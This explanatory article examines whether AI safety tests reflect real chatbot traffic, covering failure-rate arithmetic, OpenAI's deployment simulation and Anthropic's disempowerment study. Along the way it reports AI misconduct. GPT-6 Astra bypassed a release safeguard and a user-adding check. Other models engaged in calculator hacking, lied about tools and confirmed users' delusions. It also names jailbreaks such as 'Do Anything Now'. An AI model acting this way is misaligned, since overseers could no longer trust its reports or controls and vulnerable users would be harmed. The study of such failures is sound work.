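# Do AI safety tests use the prompts people really send? The dispute over representativeness

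## Test prompts, real traffic and what the disagreement is about

AI developers and outside groups test chatbot safety by sending prompts, the messages a user would type, and counting the replies that break a rule or could do harm. They often disagree about whether those prompts resemble what people really send. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) described hundreds of test conversations, including some in which Meta's chatbots went along with sexual role-play on accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Meta said the testing did not represent how most people use AI companions, and a spokesman called the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical."

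*Meta changes AI chatbots after report* (Nusca, 2025) notes that Meta did not deny its chatbots had behaved this way. The company instead disputed how often it happened. It estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to under-18s over 30 days, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta's celebrity-voiced chatbots allegedly engaged in sexually explicit conversations with minors*. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports a similar exchange in October 2026. The advocacy group Common Sense Media said ChatGPT had missed more than one in four cases where its testers thought a crisis referral was warranted. OpenAI said the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work in practice and cited its own larger-scale data.

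In both cases the outsiders had a test and the company had records of its real traffic (the conversations users have with a deployed product, also called production traffic). The company's figure is a prevalence, the share of real messages, conversations or users in which a given failure occurs. The outsiders' figure is a failure rate on prompts they chose, so it depends heavily on how they chose them.

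### Where test prompts come from

The most direct method is to draw prompts at random from a developer's logs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method, which they call deployment simulation, replays the opening of recorded conversations with a new model. They drew user messages uniformly from ChatGPT traffic and kept the conversation up to each message. Their data covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample was uniform over only part of the traffic, because it excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from OpenAI employees, enterprise customers, the coding product Codex, other companies' software, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

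Outsiders can rarely see such logs, so they use public collections, two of which come up constantly. For one of them, *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to let them publish the conversation. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they gathered about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses. They ran the service on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and warn that most of its users probably work in or around IT. Nobody had to register, which may have attracted people who wanted to type things they would not type under their own name. An August 2025 update, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, extends the collection to July 2025 and 4.74 million conversations. The ungated version omits everything that automatic filters flagged as toxic, so a safety tester who wants those conversations has to apply for the full version.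 Even from the full version, the maintainers removed about 61,000 conversations flagged for sexual content involving minors, the subject of the Meta dispute.

The other collection, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), contains a million conversations with 25 models. The researchers collected them between April and August 2023 from their own website, where visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side. Questions about coding and software dominate. Some clusters of messages are so repetitive that the researchers suspect scripts wrote them, and they caution that the mix of topics may not match the wider world. Both collections also become dated. *sharetrawl*, a dataset of conversations that users have shared by public link, estimates that public chat data lags live traffic by 6 to 12 months.

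A test set drawn from a log of real conversations is not necessarily representative, because testers can filter the log for hard cases. Zheng and colleagues picked fifty conversations in which users attempted a jailbreak, that is, tried to trick a model into producing what its developer forbids. On those fifty, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged GPT-4's replies 34% of the time. In the whole log, 109 of GPT-4's 7,304 conversations (1.5%) contained a flagged reply. Real users wrote the messages in both cases, but the first rate is more than twenty times the second. OpenAI filtered in the same way for its "challenging prompts", selecting real conversations that earlier models had handled badly.

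The alternative is a constructed test set, which people write or a model generates for the purpose. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Singapore's government technology agency assembled 1,600 basic prompts for testing public-sector chatbots, then inserted them into templates of known attacks to make 33,600. Companies also hire people to write prompts. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* describes how Meta's contractors opened dummy accounts and sent rival chatbots more than 45,000 prompts in one round, some phrased as messages from teenagers in distress. That round ended in August 2025, four months after Meta called the Journal's teenage test accounts hypothetical.

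When a single message is not enough, a model can play the user for a whole conversation. Anthropic's tool Petri uses this method to generate multi-turn conversations designed to draw out deception, cooperation with misuse and other high-stakes failures.

Constructed prompt sets vary widely in their share of unsafe requests. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 1,993 prompts for testing reasoning models, the share is 57%. It is a stress test, meaning that it deliberately over-represents difficult, dangerous or hostile inputs. When Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 model-written instructions for training chatbots, it flagged 0.01% of them, against 6% of user messages in WildChat. These percentages are based on different labels, so the comparison is rough, but a constructed set can clearly have a much higher or much lower share of unsafe requests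 than real traffic.

### One log, three failure rates

Researchers who sample a log at random still have to choose whether to count messages, conversations or users. Suppose ten people write 100 messages to a chatbot in 20 conversations. Nine of them have one conversation each and write four messages in it. The tenth, a heavy user, writes the other 64 messages across the other 11 conversations. A grader, the person or model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure, finds four bad replies, each in a different conversation. The table gives the failure rate if the heavy user received all four bad replies and if four different people received one each.

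| Unit | Total in the log | All four failures hit the heavy user | Four people get one failure each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 4% | 4% |
| Conversations | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Users | 10 | 10% | 40% |

All of these are failure rates of the same chatbot in the same week. The message rate is the same whether one person has four bad experiences or four people have one each, and people care about that difference for a harm like encouraging self-injury. The unit also affects whose conversations are in the sample. Sampling by message picks the heavy user 64% of the time, sampling by conversation 55%, and sampling by user 10%.

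The effect is just as large in real data. The most frequent jailbreak text in WildChat, a role-play script called Narotica, occurs 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. "Do Anything Now" occurs 2,337 times and came from 531 users. Narotica worked 62% of the time and Do Anything Now 16%, so their combined success rate is about 45% when weighted by occurrences and about 29% when weighted by users.

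Published studies use different units, and the difference is not always obvious. Williams and colleagues sampled messages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations, but had each model rewrite only the final reply and graded only that. Zheng and colleagues counted a conversation as unsafe if the moderation tool flagged any message in it, which gave 5%. Their rule can count a bad reply in the middle of a long conversation, which Sheahan and Carroll's method would miss. Meta's 0.02% is a share of responses, so a parent cannot learn from it how many teenagers saw such a response.

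### Share times failure rate

Most of the apparent contradiction between testers and developers comes down to one piece of arithmetic. Sort all prompts into kinds, so that every prompt belongs to exactly one. Write p for the share of traffic that a kind makes up and f for the fraction of prompts of that kind on which the chatbot fails. The overall failure rate R is then the sum, over all kinds, of share times failure rate:

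R = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

The prompt distribution is the list of each kind of prompt's share of the total. Both real traffic and test sets have one, whether or not a test set's makers thought about it.

Suppose that messages from people in crisis are 0.2% of traffic and that the chatbot fails on 25% of them, but on only 0.01% of everything else. In a million messages, it would fail on 500 of the 2,000 crisis messages and about 100 of the 998,000 others, for an overall failure rate of about 0.06%. A developer with logs of all the traffic would find that overall rate, while someone testing only crisis messages would find a rate of 25%.

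Both figures are correct. The developer's 0.06% is the chance that a message picked at random from all traffic gets a bad reply, and the tester's 25% is the chance that a message from someone in crisis does. In this example, messages from people in crisis make up one five-hundredth of the traffic but account for five-sixths of the failures. It would be a mistake to present 25% as the product's overall failure rate, or to offer 0.06% as reassurance to someone in crisis.

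A small random sample can miss the problem altogether. A thousand messages drawn from this traffic would include about two crisis messages, and the chance that the sample contains no failure of any kind is about 55%. Larger samples help, but they may need to be very large. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that 100,000 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. A tester can estimate the overall rate with fewer messages by deliberately oversampling crisis messages, measuring the failure rate on them precisely, and multiplying it by their true share of traffic. Williams and colleagues propose this method, called stratified sampling, as a future way to estimate failures too rare for their uniform sample.

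But this correction requires the true share, which usually only the developer knows. A tester who finds a 25% failure rate on crisis prompts cannot work out how common those failures are in real traffic without knowing how common such prompts are. Without similar information, a reader of Meta's 0.02% figure cannot work out how often the chatbots accepted invitations to sexual role-play. If one in a thousand messages from under-18s contained such an invitation, and the chatbots gave sexual replies only to those messages, then 0.02% of responses would mean that they accepted one invitation in five. If invitations were ten times as common, the same figure would mean that they accepted one in fifty.

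Failure rates depend on the grader as well as the prompts. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) pairs the prompts of five benchmarks with the scoring methods of all five. The safest and least safe models keep their places across the 25 combinations, but fine-tuned models, which have extra training for a particular purpose, change rank. In WildChat, one automatic filter flagged 8.1% of user messages as toxic and another flagged 6.1%, but both flagged only 3.7%. Two testers can therefore send identical prompts and report different failure rates, so some disputes that seem to be about representativeness are really about what counts as a failure.

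### Five things "unrepresentative" can mean

The simplest complaint is that some topics appear more often in tests than in real traffic. Nobody, including the people who build stress tests, claims that 57% of what people ask a chatbot is unsafe. Reweighting the test results by topic corrects this mismatch once each topic's share of real traffic is known.

A test can also cover the right topic but word its prompts differently from the way users would. Zhao and colleagues observed that real users leave requests vague, switch languages and change the subject. One WildChat user typed only "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". Some safety benchmarks, by contrast, consist of multiple-choice questions, which Goh and colleagues note is nothing like how people talk to a chatbot. Wording can change the outcome. In one example from *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*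 (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 refused a discriminatory request from a standard benchmark but behaved inconsistently when the researchers rephrased it.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Using standard measures of text similarity, it finds the harmful prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since requests for bomb instructions ought to look different from requests for help with a spreadsheet. The comparison also doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble what real attackers write, because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

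Many tests send one message to a fresh chatbot, but a worrying exchange may come after hours or weeks of talk. Logs of real conversations do not necessarily solve this, because about 67% of the WildChat conversations in Sheahan and Carroll's sample had two user messages or fewer. Earlier conversations can matter too. Describing Common Sense Media's testing in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) says that new accounts triggered no alerts to parents even after an hour of talk about self-harm, while four alerts did arrive on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

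Tests can also differ from real use in the product's settings and tools. A deployed chatbot is a model plus a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), filters, and often a search tool or document store. Goh and colleagues cite research in which connecting a model to a document store or making small changes to its system prompt made it less safe. A test of the model alone may therefore be too harsh or too lenient. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI because the safety training inside the model is only one of the three layers of protection the audit distinguishes.

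Last, testers may differ from the people they stand in for, as when Common Sense Media's testers posed as teenagers. OpenAI told Fried that its system for estimating a user's age relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks. A tester who says she is 13 on a new adult account may therefore get a different product from the one a real 13-year-old gets after a month of use.

Only the complaint about topics is purely about the share of each kind of prompt. The problems described by the other four can change the failure rate itself. A test might measure a 25% failure rate on its crisis prompts when the true rate for real people in crisis is 10% or 40%. In principle, the kinds of prompt could be defined finely enough to account for wording, history, settings and user, but nobody knows the share of each of those narrower kinds.

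Companies often mix these complaints. Meta's spokesman was talking about how often the topic comes up when he called the Journal's scenario fringe, and about the course of the conversation when he objected to people who "spend hours manipulating our products". OpenAI objected that many of the parental-alert tests took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which is a complaint about the product's settings. Each complaint calls for different evidence, and a log showing that a topic is rare settles only the one about frequency.

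There are four main positions on whether test prompts must match real use. Some researchers want safety measured on real conversations, because only a representative sample shows how often a product fails its users. Defenders of stress tests want testers to seek out rare and dangerous requests, because the worst harms may be too infrequent for an ordinary sample to catch. Others draw on testing theory to argue that a test is good or bad only for a particular claim. On this view, a test's ecological validity, roughly how far its results hold in the settings people care about, depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Critics of usage logs add that the logs are not neutral evidence either, since they reflect who uses a product, who consents to share their data and what the developer decides to keep.

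## The case for measuring safety on real conversations

Researchers who want to measure safety on real conversations argue that a failure rate is meaningful to the public only if each kind of prompt makes up the same share of the test as it does of real use. Otherwise, nobody can multiply the failure rate by the number of messages to estimate how many bad replies people will get.

A test with the wrong mix of prompts can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose again that 0.2% of a chatbot's messages come from people in crisis. Model A fails on 10% of those messages and 0.01% of everything else, while model B fails on 5% and 0.05%. On a test consisting only of crisis messages, B fails half as often as A. In a million real messages, A gives about 300 bad replies and B about 600. Someone might still choose B, because failing a person in crisis is worse than most other failures, but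 they would need both sets of numbers to decide sensibly.

OpenAI's own figures, which Williams and colleagues published, show this kind of reversal. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on OpenAI's challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while failures of that kind in ChatGPT traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. For extremism, every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 scored zero failures on the challenging prompts, so the prompts gave no indication that the rate in traffic rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (though the 0.8 rests on only a couple of flagged replies).

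### Failures nobody thought to test for

Test writers can only cover the failures they have thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to look for others. At OpenAI, Sheahan had AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

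One user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources, confidently described a different earthquake, and told the user several times that there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. Another user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data and got one that deleted entire rows, with no warning and no backup. A test made up of harmful requests would miss both failures, because neither user wanted anything harmful.

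Sheahan's examples show that such failures exist, but not how common they are. Her method also starts from unhappy users, so it is likely to miss people who were pleased with a reply that harmed them.

GPT-5.1 had a stranger failure, in which it used its web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, meaning behaviour that is rewarded in training without being what the developers wanted. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT traffic during the period they studied. When they later replayed real conversations with GPT-5.1, an automated audit of its replies detected calculator hacking, so the same method would have caught it before release. That is encouraging, but it is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and the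 researchers already knew about the problem when they ran the audit.

### What a clean result leaves open

Developers sometimes answer that their models pass the standard collections of harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines how much this proves by comparing two of the best-known collections, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), with real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It measures similarity in two ways. The first compares the words that texts share, giving more weight to distinctive ones. The second compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. By the first measure, the average similarity is 0.18 among the benchmark prompts and 0.057 between them and the real queries. By the second, the figures are 0.19 and 0.055.

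These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because real queries probably have little in common with one another either. If we instead measure the distance between whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench are about as far from each other as from the real queries.

The paper's better argument is logical and doesn't depend on measuring how similar test prompts are to real ones. If a model gives no harmful replies to AdvBench's 520 prompts, and those prompts are a fair sample of some larger pool, a tester can be 95% confident that the model's failure rate on that pool is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. This doesn't limit the failure rate on other prompts. A chatbot could refuse every request for bomb instructions and still give dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products. It would pass a test that had no questions about cleaning, even if most users asked about cleaning and got dangerous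 answers.

To get from the test to real use, a tester needs a linking assumption, a claim about how the two sets of prompts relate. One simple version is that no kind of prompt is more than w times as common in real traffic as in the test. As before, p is a kind's share of real traffic and f is the model's failure rate on it. Write q for its share of the test. Since each p is at most w times the matching q,

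p₁f₁ + … + pₙfₙ ≤ w × (q₁f₁ + … + qₙfₙ)

The overall failure rate in real traffic is therefore at most w times the rate on the test. If w were 10, AdvBench's 0.57% would mean a rate of at most 5.7% in real traffic. But most of what people send is ordinary requests, which don't belong in a collection of harmful ones, so their q is zero and no value of w gives a limit. The tester would instead have to assume that a model which refuses harmful requests also behaves well on ordinary ones, and would need evidence for that.

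The paper accepts that AdvBench's prompts could differ greatly from ordinary chat and still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intended. Likewise, a model that responds safely in ordinary conversations may still respond unsafely to attackers.

### How deployment simulation works

Recorded conversations have a drawback for anyone deciding whether to release a new model, because an older model wrote the replies. OpenAI's deployment simulation gets around this by taking the opening of each sampled conversation, which the researchers call the prefix, and having the new model write the next reply. Williams and colleagues simulated only one reply per conversation because longer continuations did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

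An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on OpenAI's list. The researchers add any they want to track and freeze the grader for each category. In this study, the grader was GPT-5 Thinking with a fixed set of instructions, and it judged only the final reply. Freezing it means nobody can make a forecast look better by changing the definition of a failure later. The forecast is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic and compare the two rates.

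Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of content or conversation that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as hate, help with self-harm and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly failures of honesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to be working in the background. Of the roughly 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4's deployment, and about 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

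The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. OpenAI's public summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the GPT-5.4 predictions simply as pre-registered. Making forecasts before seeing the outcomes is a more important safeguard than making them before release.

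### How the forecasts did

The best result concerns the direction of change. For nine categories, Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with the challenging prompts across three releases. In 13 cases the rate in real traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the challenging prompts in 7, about what chance would give. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses came from extremism, where they showed no change because every model scored zero. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

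The forecast rates were also fairly close to the real ones. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.67 per 100,000. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A correlation of 1 would mean the points lie on a straight line.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some failures are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any method that separates the common ones from the rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail at the same rates as GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

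Williams and colleagues tested the simulation against that same simple assumption. The simulation's forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. The revised forecasts had seemed to do better, with a p-value of 0.20, until the researchers found that GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts had been entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. That error made the simple assumption look worse than it was.

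The simulation did better than rate estimates derived from the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not count this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

The table shows three of the simulation's successes for GPT-5.4 and three of its failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
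|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools, which covers misreporting or inventing a tool's results, became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. But its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted that the problem would nearly disappear, with 17 cases in a million replies. Instead, the problem became three times as common, with 352 cases in a million. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

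They explain the overall tie by noting that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which makes a forecast of "no change" hard to beat. By their measure of forecast error, the simulation beat that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that did not. Developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will change. The simulation's forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's actual rates by at least 1.5-fold in eight categories, and only five of those moved in the forecast direction. The other three are the failures in the table. Comparing simulated rates for both the old and new models is safer because it cancels some of the simulation's bias, and Williams and colleagues did this when they tested direction.

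### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people send the new model different prompts, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment as well as on the older ones from GPT-5.2's. The prompts in that second replay came from the right period, so any remaining gap between it and GPT-5.4's real traffic must come from the replay environment. The gap between the two replays must come from the prompts. The two errors multiply:

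actual rate ÷ forecast = (actual rate ÷ replay on new prompts) × (replay on new prompts ÷ forecast)

The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the replies and ChatGPT's own, which they say they have since fixed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search or a file may not return the same result in a replay as in the original conversation.

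This complicates the case for real conversations a little. Advocates of representative testing worry most about the prompts, but using slightly old ones did limited damage to the forecasts, less than getting the product's settings and tools wrong. However, the finding covers successive versions of one chatbot, and Williams and colleagues warn against extending it to a model with major new abilities. Prompts further from current use also make the forecasts worse, as replaying WildChat's older conversations raised the average error from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

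For a typical category, the failure rate also varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's system prompt may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers had drawn prefixes from long periods to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent traffic would probably have been better.

Unlike a clean result on AdvBench, a clean result on a random sample limits how common a problem can be in the traffic sampled. The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. If the audit catches any kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and there are at most ten new kinds to find, then with 95% confidence any new kind occurs in fewer than about one in 35,000 replies. Both conditions are assumptions, and the first is a strong one. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure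 behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it still uses stress tests for rare, severe risks.

### Representative tasks in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI now includes results from deployment simulation in some of its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores on challenging prompts, with a warning that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also reports a simulation based on 54,218 ordinary work tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

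An agent can delete files or send data elsewhere, so testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it a reconstructed copy of the workspace where it could run code. When a judge model was shown a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

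GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each completed the last step of every task. A monitor then rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 meant behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. It gave Astra 34 flags at level 3 (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 (0.135%), and gave neither a 4. Astra also received milder flags on fewer tasks (13.62%, against 19.46% for Sol), although the monitor flagged it more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

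The card also shows that a constructed test can miss a kind of failure that appears in ordinary tasks. In one such test, a reviewing model blocked an action and OpenAI checked whether the agent would try to get around the block. Astra never did. But in the simulation, when a safeguard allowed software releases only from the main branch of the code, Astra rewrote the release script to make an exception. In another task, the normal route for adding users to a workspace rejected Astra's request, so it added them directly to the database.

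OpenAI treats the simulation as evidence about risk inside the company, because outside customers use Codex differently. The figures are also forecasts. When the card first came out, OpenAI could not have finished the method's final step, which is to compare them with what the model did after release.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

A developer can also measure failures in the conversations its current model has had. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this with 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They looked for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

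One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from none to severe. Of the three kinds, potential for distorting someone's view of reality was most often rated severe, in 0.076% of conversations. This category includes confirming a user's delusions and making up information. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports a rate of one in 6,000 for action distortion, where someone hands over personal decisions to the chatbot. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

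Sharma and colleagues calculate that 0.076% of conversations would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. That calculation requires a representative sample.

The rates varied widely by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, as did roughly 5% of those about health and wellness and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, also varied by subject. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risks for someone who uses a chatbot mainly to talk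 about their marriage.

Many of the worst cases would be hard to write as test prompts. In one group of conversations, Claude spent 30 to 50 exchanges or more agreeing that users were the targets of surveillance and organised stalking, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it wrote romantic messages for people to send, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. Users came back for the next line, sometimes more than 100 times in a single conversation.

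In a separate set of rated chats, users gave more thumbs-up than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A developer who looks for failures only among complaints, or among users whose mood gets worse, could easily miss such chats.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them. They found that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

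The rates for potential harm could be wrong in either direction. The first filter missed a little over 10% of the relevant conversations. The second model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is good agreement for most purposes, but the model could still have confused moderate harm with severe harm. Because failures are so rare, even a few false alarms have a large effect on the rate. The 0.076% represents about 1,100 conversations, and if the process wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about 750 of them.

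## The case for deliberately testing rare and dangerous requests

A random sample of real conversations contains very few of the requests that worry safety researchers most. Defenders of stress tests think testers should seek out those requests, even if the resulting test looks nothing like ordinary use.

### A small share of a very large number

A company with hundreds of millions of users can fail many people even if its failures are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI data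 reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). At that scale, 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000. The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

The shares of messages are even lower, with about 0.05% containing explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts and 0.01% containing signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five of the first kind and one of the second. A tester sampling at random would have to draw about five million messages to collect 500 with signs of psychosis or mania.

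OpenAI says it does not rely on usage data alone because these cases are so rare. It also warns that its estimates may change substantially as its definitions and methods develop and its users' behaviour changes. It notes that a detector sensitive enough to catch a useful share of the real cases will also raise some false alarms, which matter more when real cases are rare. The same problem affects Anthropic's disempowerment rates.

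Rarity would matter less if all failures were equally bad, but an overall failure rate gives a wrong date in a history essay the same weight as encouragement to commit suicide. To take severity into account, write c for the harm that one failure of a given kind does. The expected harm per message is then

H = p₁f₁c₁ + p₂f₂c₂ + … + pₙfₙcₙ

Suppose one message in ten million asks for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, and the chatbot helps one time in ten. That is one failure per 100 million messages, too rare for any random sample of practical size to detect. But if one such failure does as much harm as a million wrong answers, it adds as much to the total harm as giving wrong answers to 1% of all messages. Nobody can say precisely how harmful each kind of failure is, and people will disagree about it, but the argument holds as long as some harms are vastly worse than others.

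### Attackers choose their prompts

Calculating a failure rate from shares of traffic also assumes that those shares stay roughly the same. That is reasonable for requests for relationship advice, but an attacker who finds a prompt that works will use it again and pass it on, so the prompt becomes more common because the chatbot fails on it. In WildChat, the people who used the Narotica jailbreak sent it more than 18 times each on average. A developer who learns that a jailbreak made up 0.001% of last month's traffic therefore still knows little about its share next month.

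A determined attacker needs only one prompt that works, so testers need to know whether one exists and how much effort it takes to find. OpenAI has changed its jailbreak tests accordingly. Its older test, StrongReject, inserted known jailbreaks into a fixed set of forbidden requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) replaces it with conversations in which the attacker probes, adapts and escalates, and reports the model's worst-case performance instead of its average. The results depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the new model did worse than its predecessor on this test, but OpenAI calls the result provisional, partly because scores vary more when the attacker has a large budget.

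Some stress tests don't aim to measure a rate. In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence*. *Artificial Intelligence* showed that GAO's testers could get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtain feasible attack plans, but it didn't show how often such attempts succeed.

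### How OpenAI builds its challenging prompts

OpenAI used to publish results on a standard set of requests for forbidden content. By August 2025, when it released the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its recent models were scoring close to 100%, so the set could no longer show which model was safer. OpenAI then moved to a harder set, which it calls both "challenging prompts" and "Production Benchmarks". These prompts cover several languages, and many consist of several rounds of conversation.

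OpenAI has become clearer about what the set represents. The GPT-5 card called the conversations "representative of production data" but also said OpenAI had designed the set to be more difficult. By March 2026, OpenAI was describing the conversations as "representative of challenging examples from production data". It now explains that it built the set around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

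The difference is large. On these prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant broke OpenAI's rules in 12% of the self-harm conversations, 19% of those involving sexual content and 30% of those involving gore. For the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also replayed typical conversations and estimated that 0.0466% of all replies would break its rules on harassment. That estimate is a share of replies on every subject, whereas each of the higher rates covers only hard conversations about one subject.

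Both figures also exclude the effect of ChatGPT's filters, because OpenAI tests the model without them. OpenAI says it has an additional safeguard to stop graphic erotica from reaching users. If that safeguard works, users see fewer failures than either kind of test suggests.

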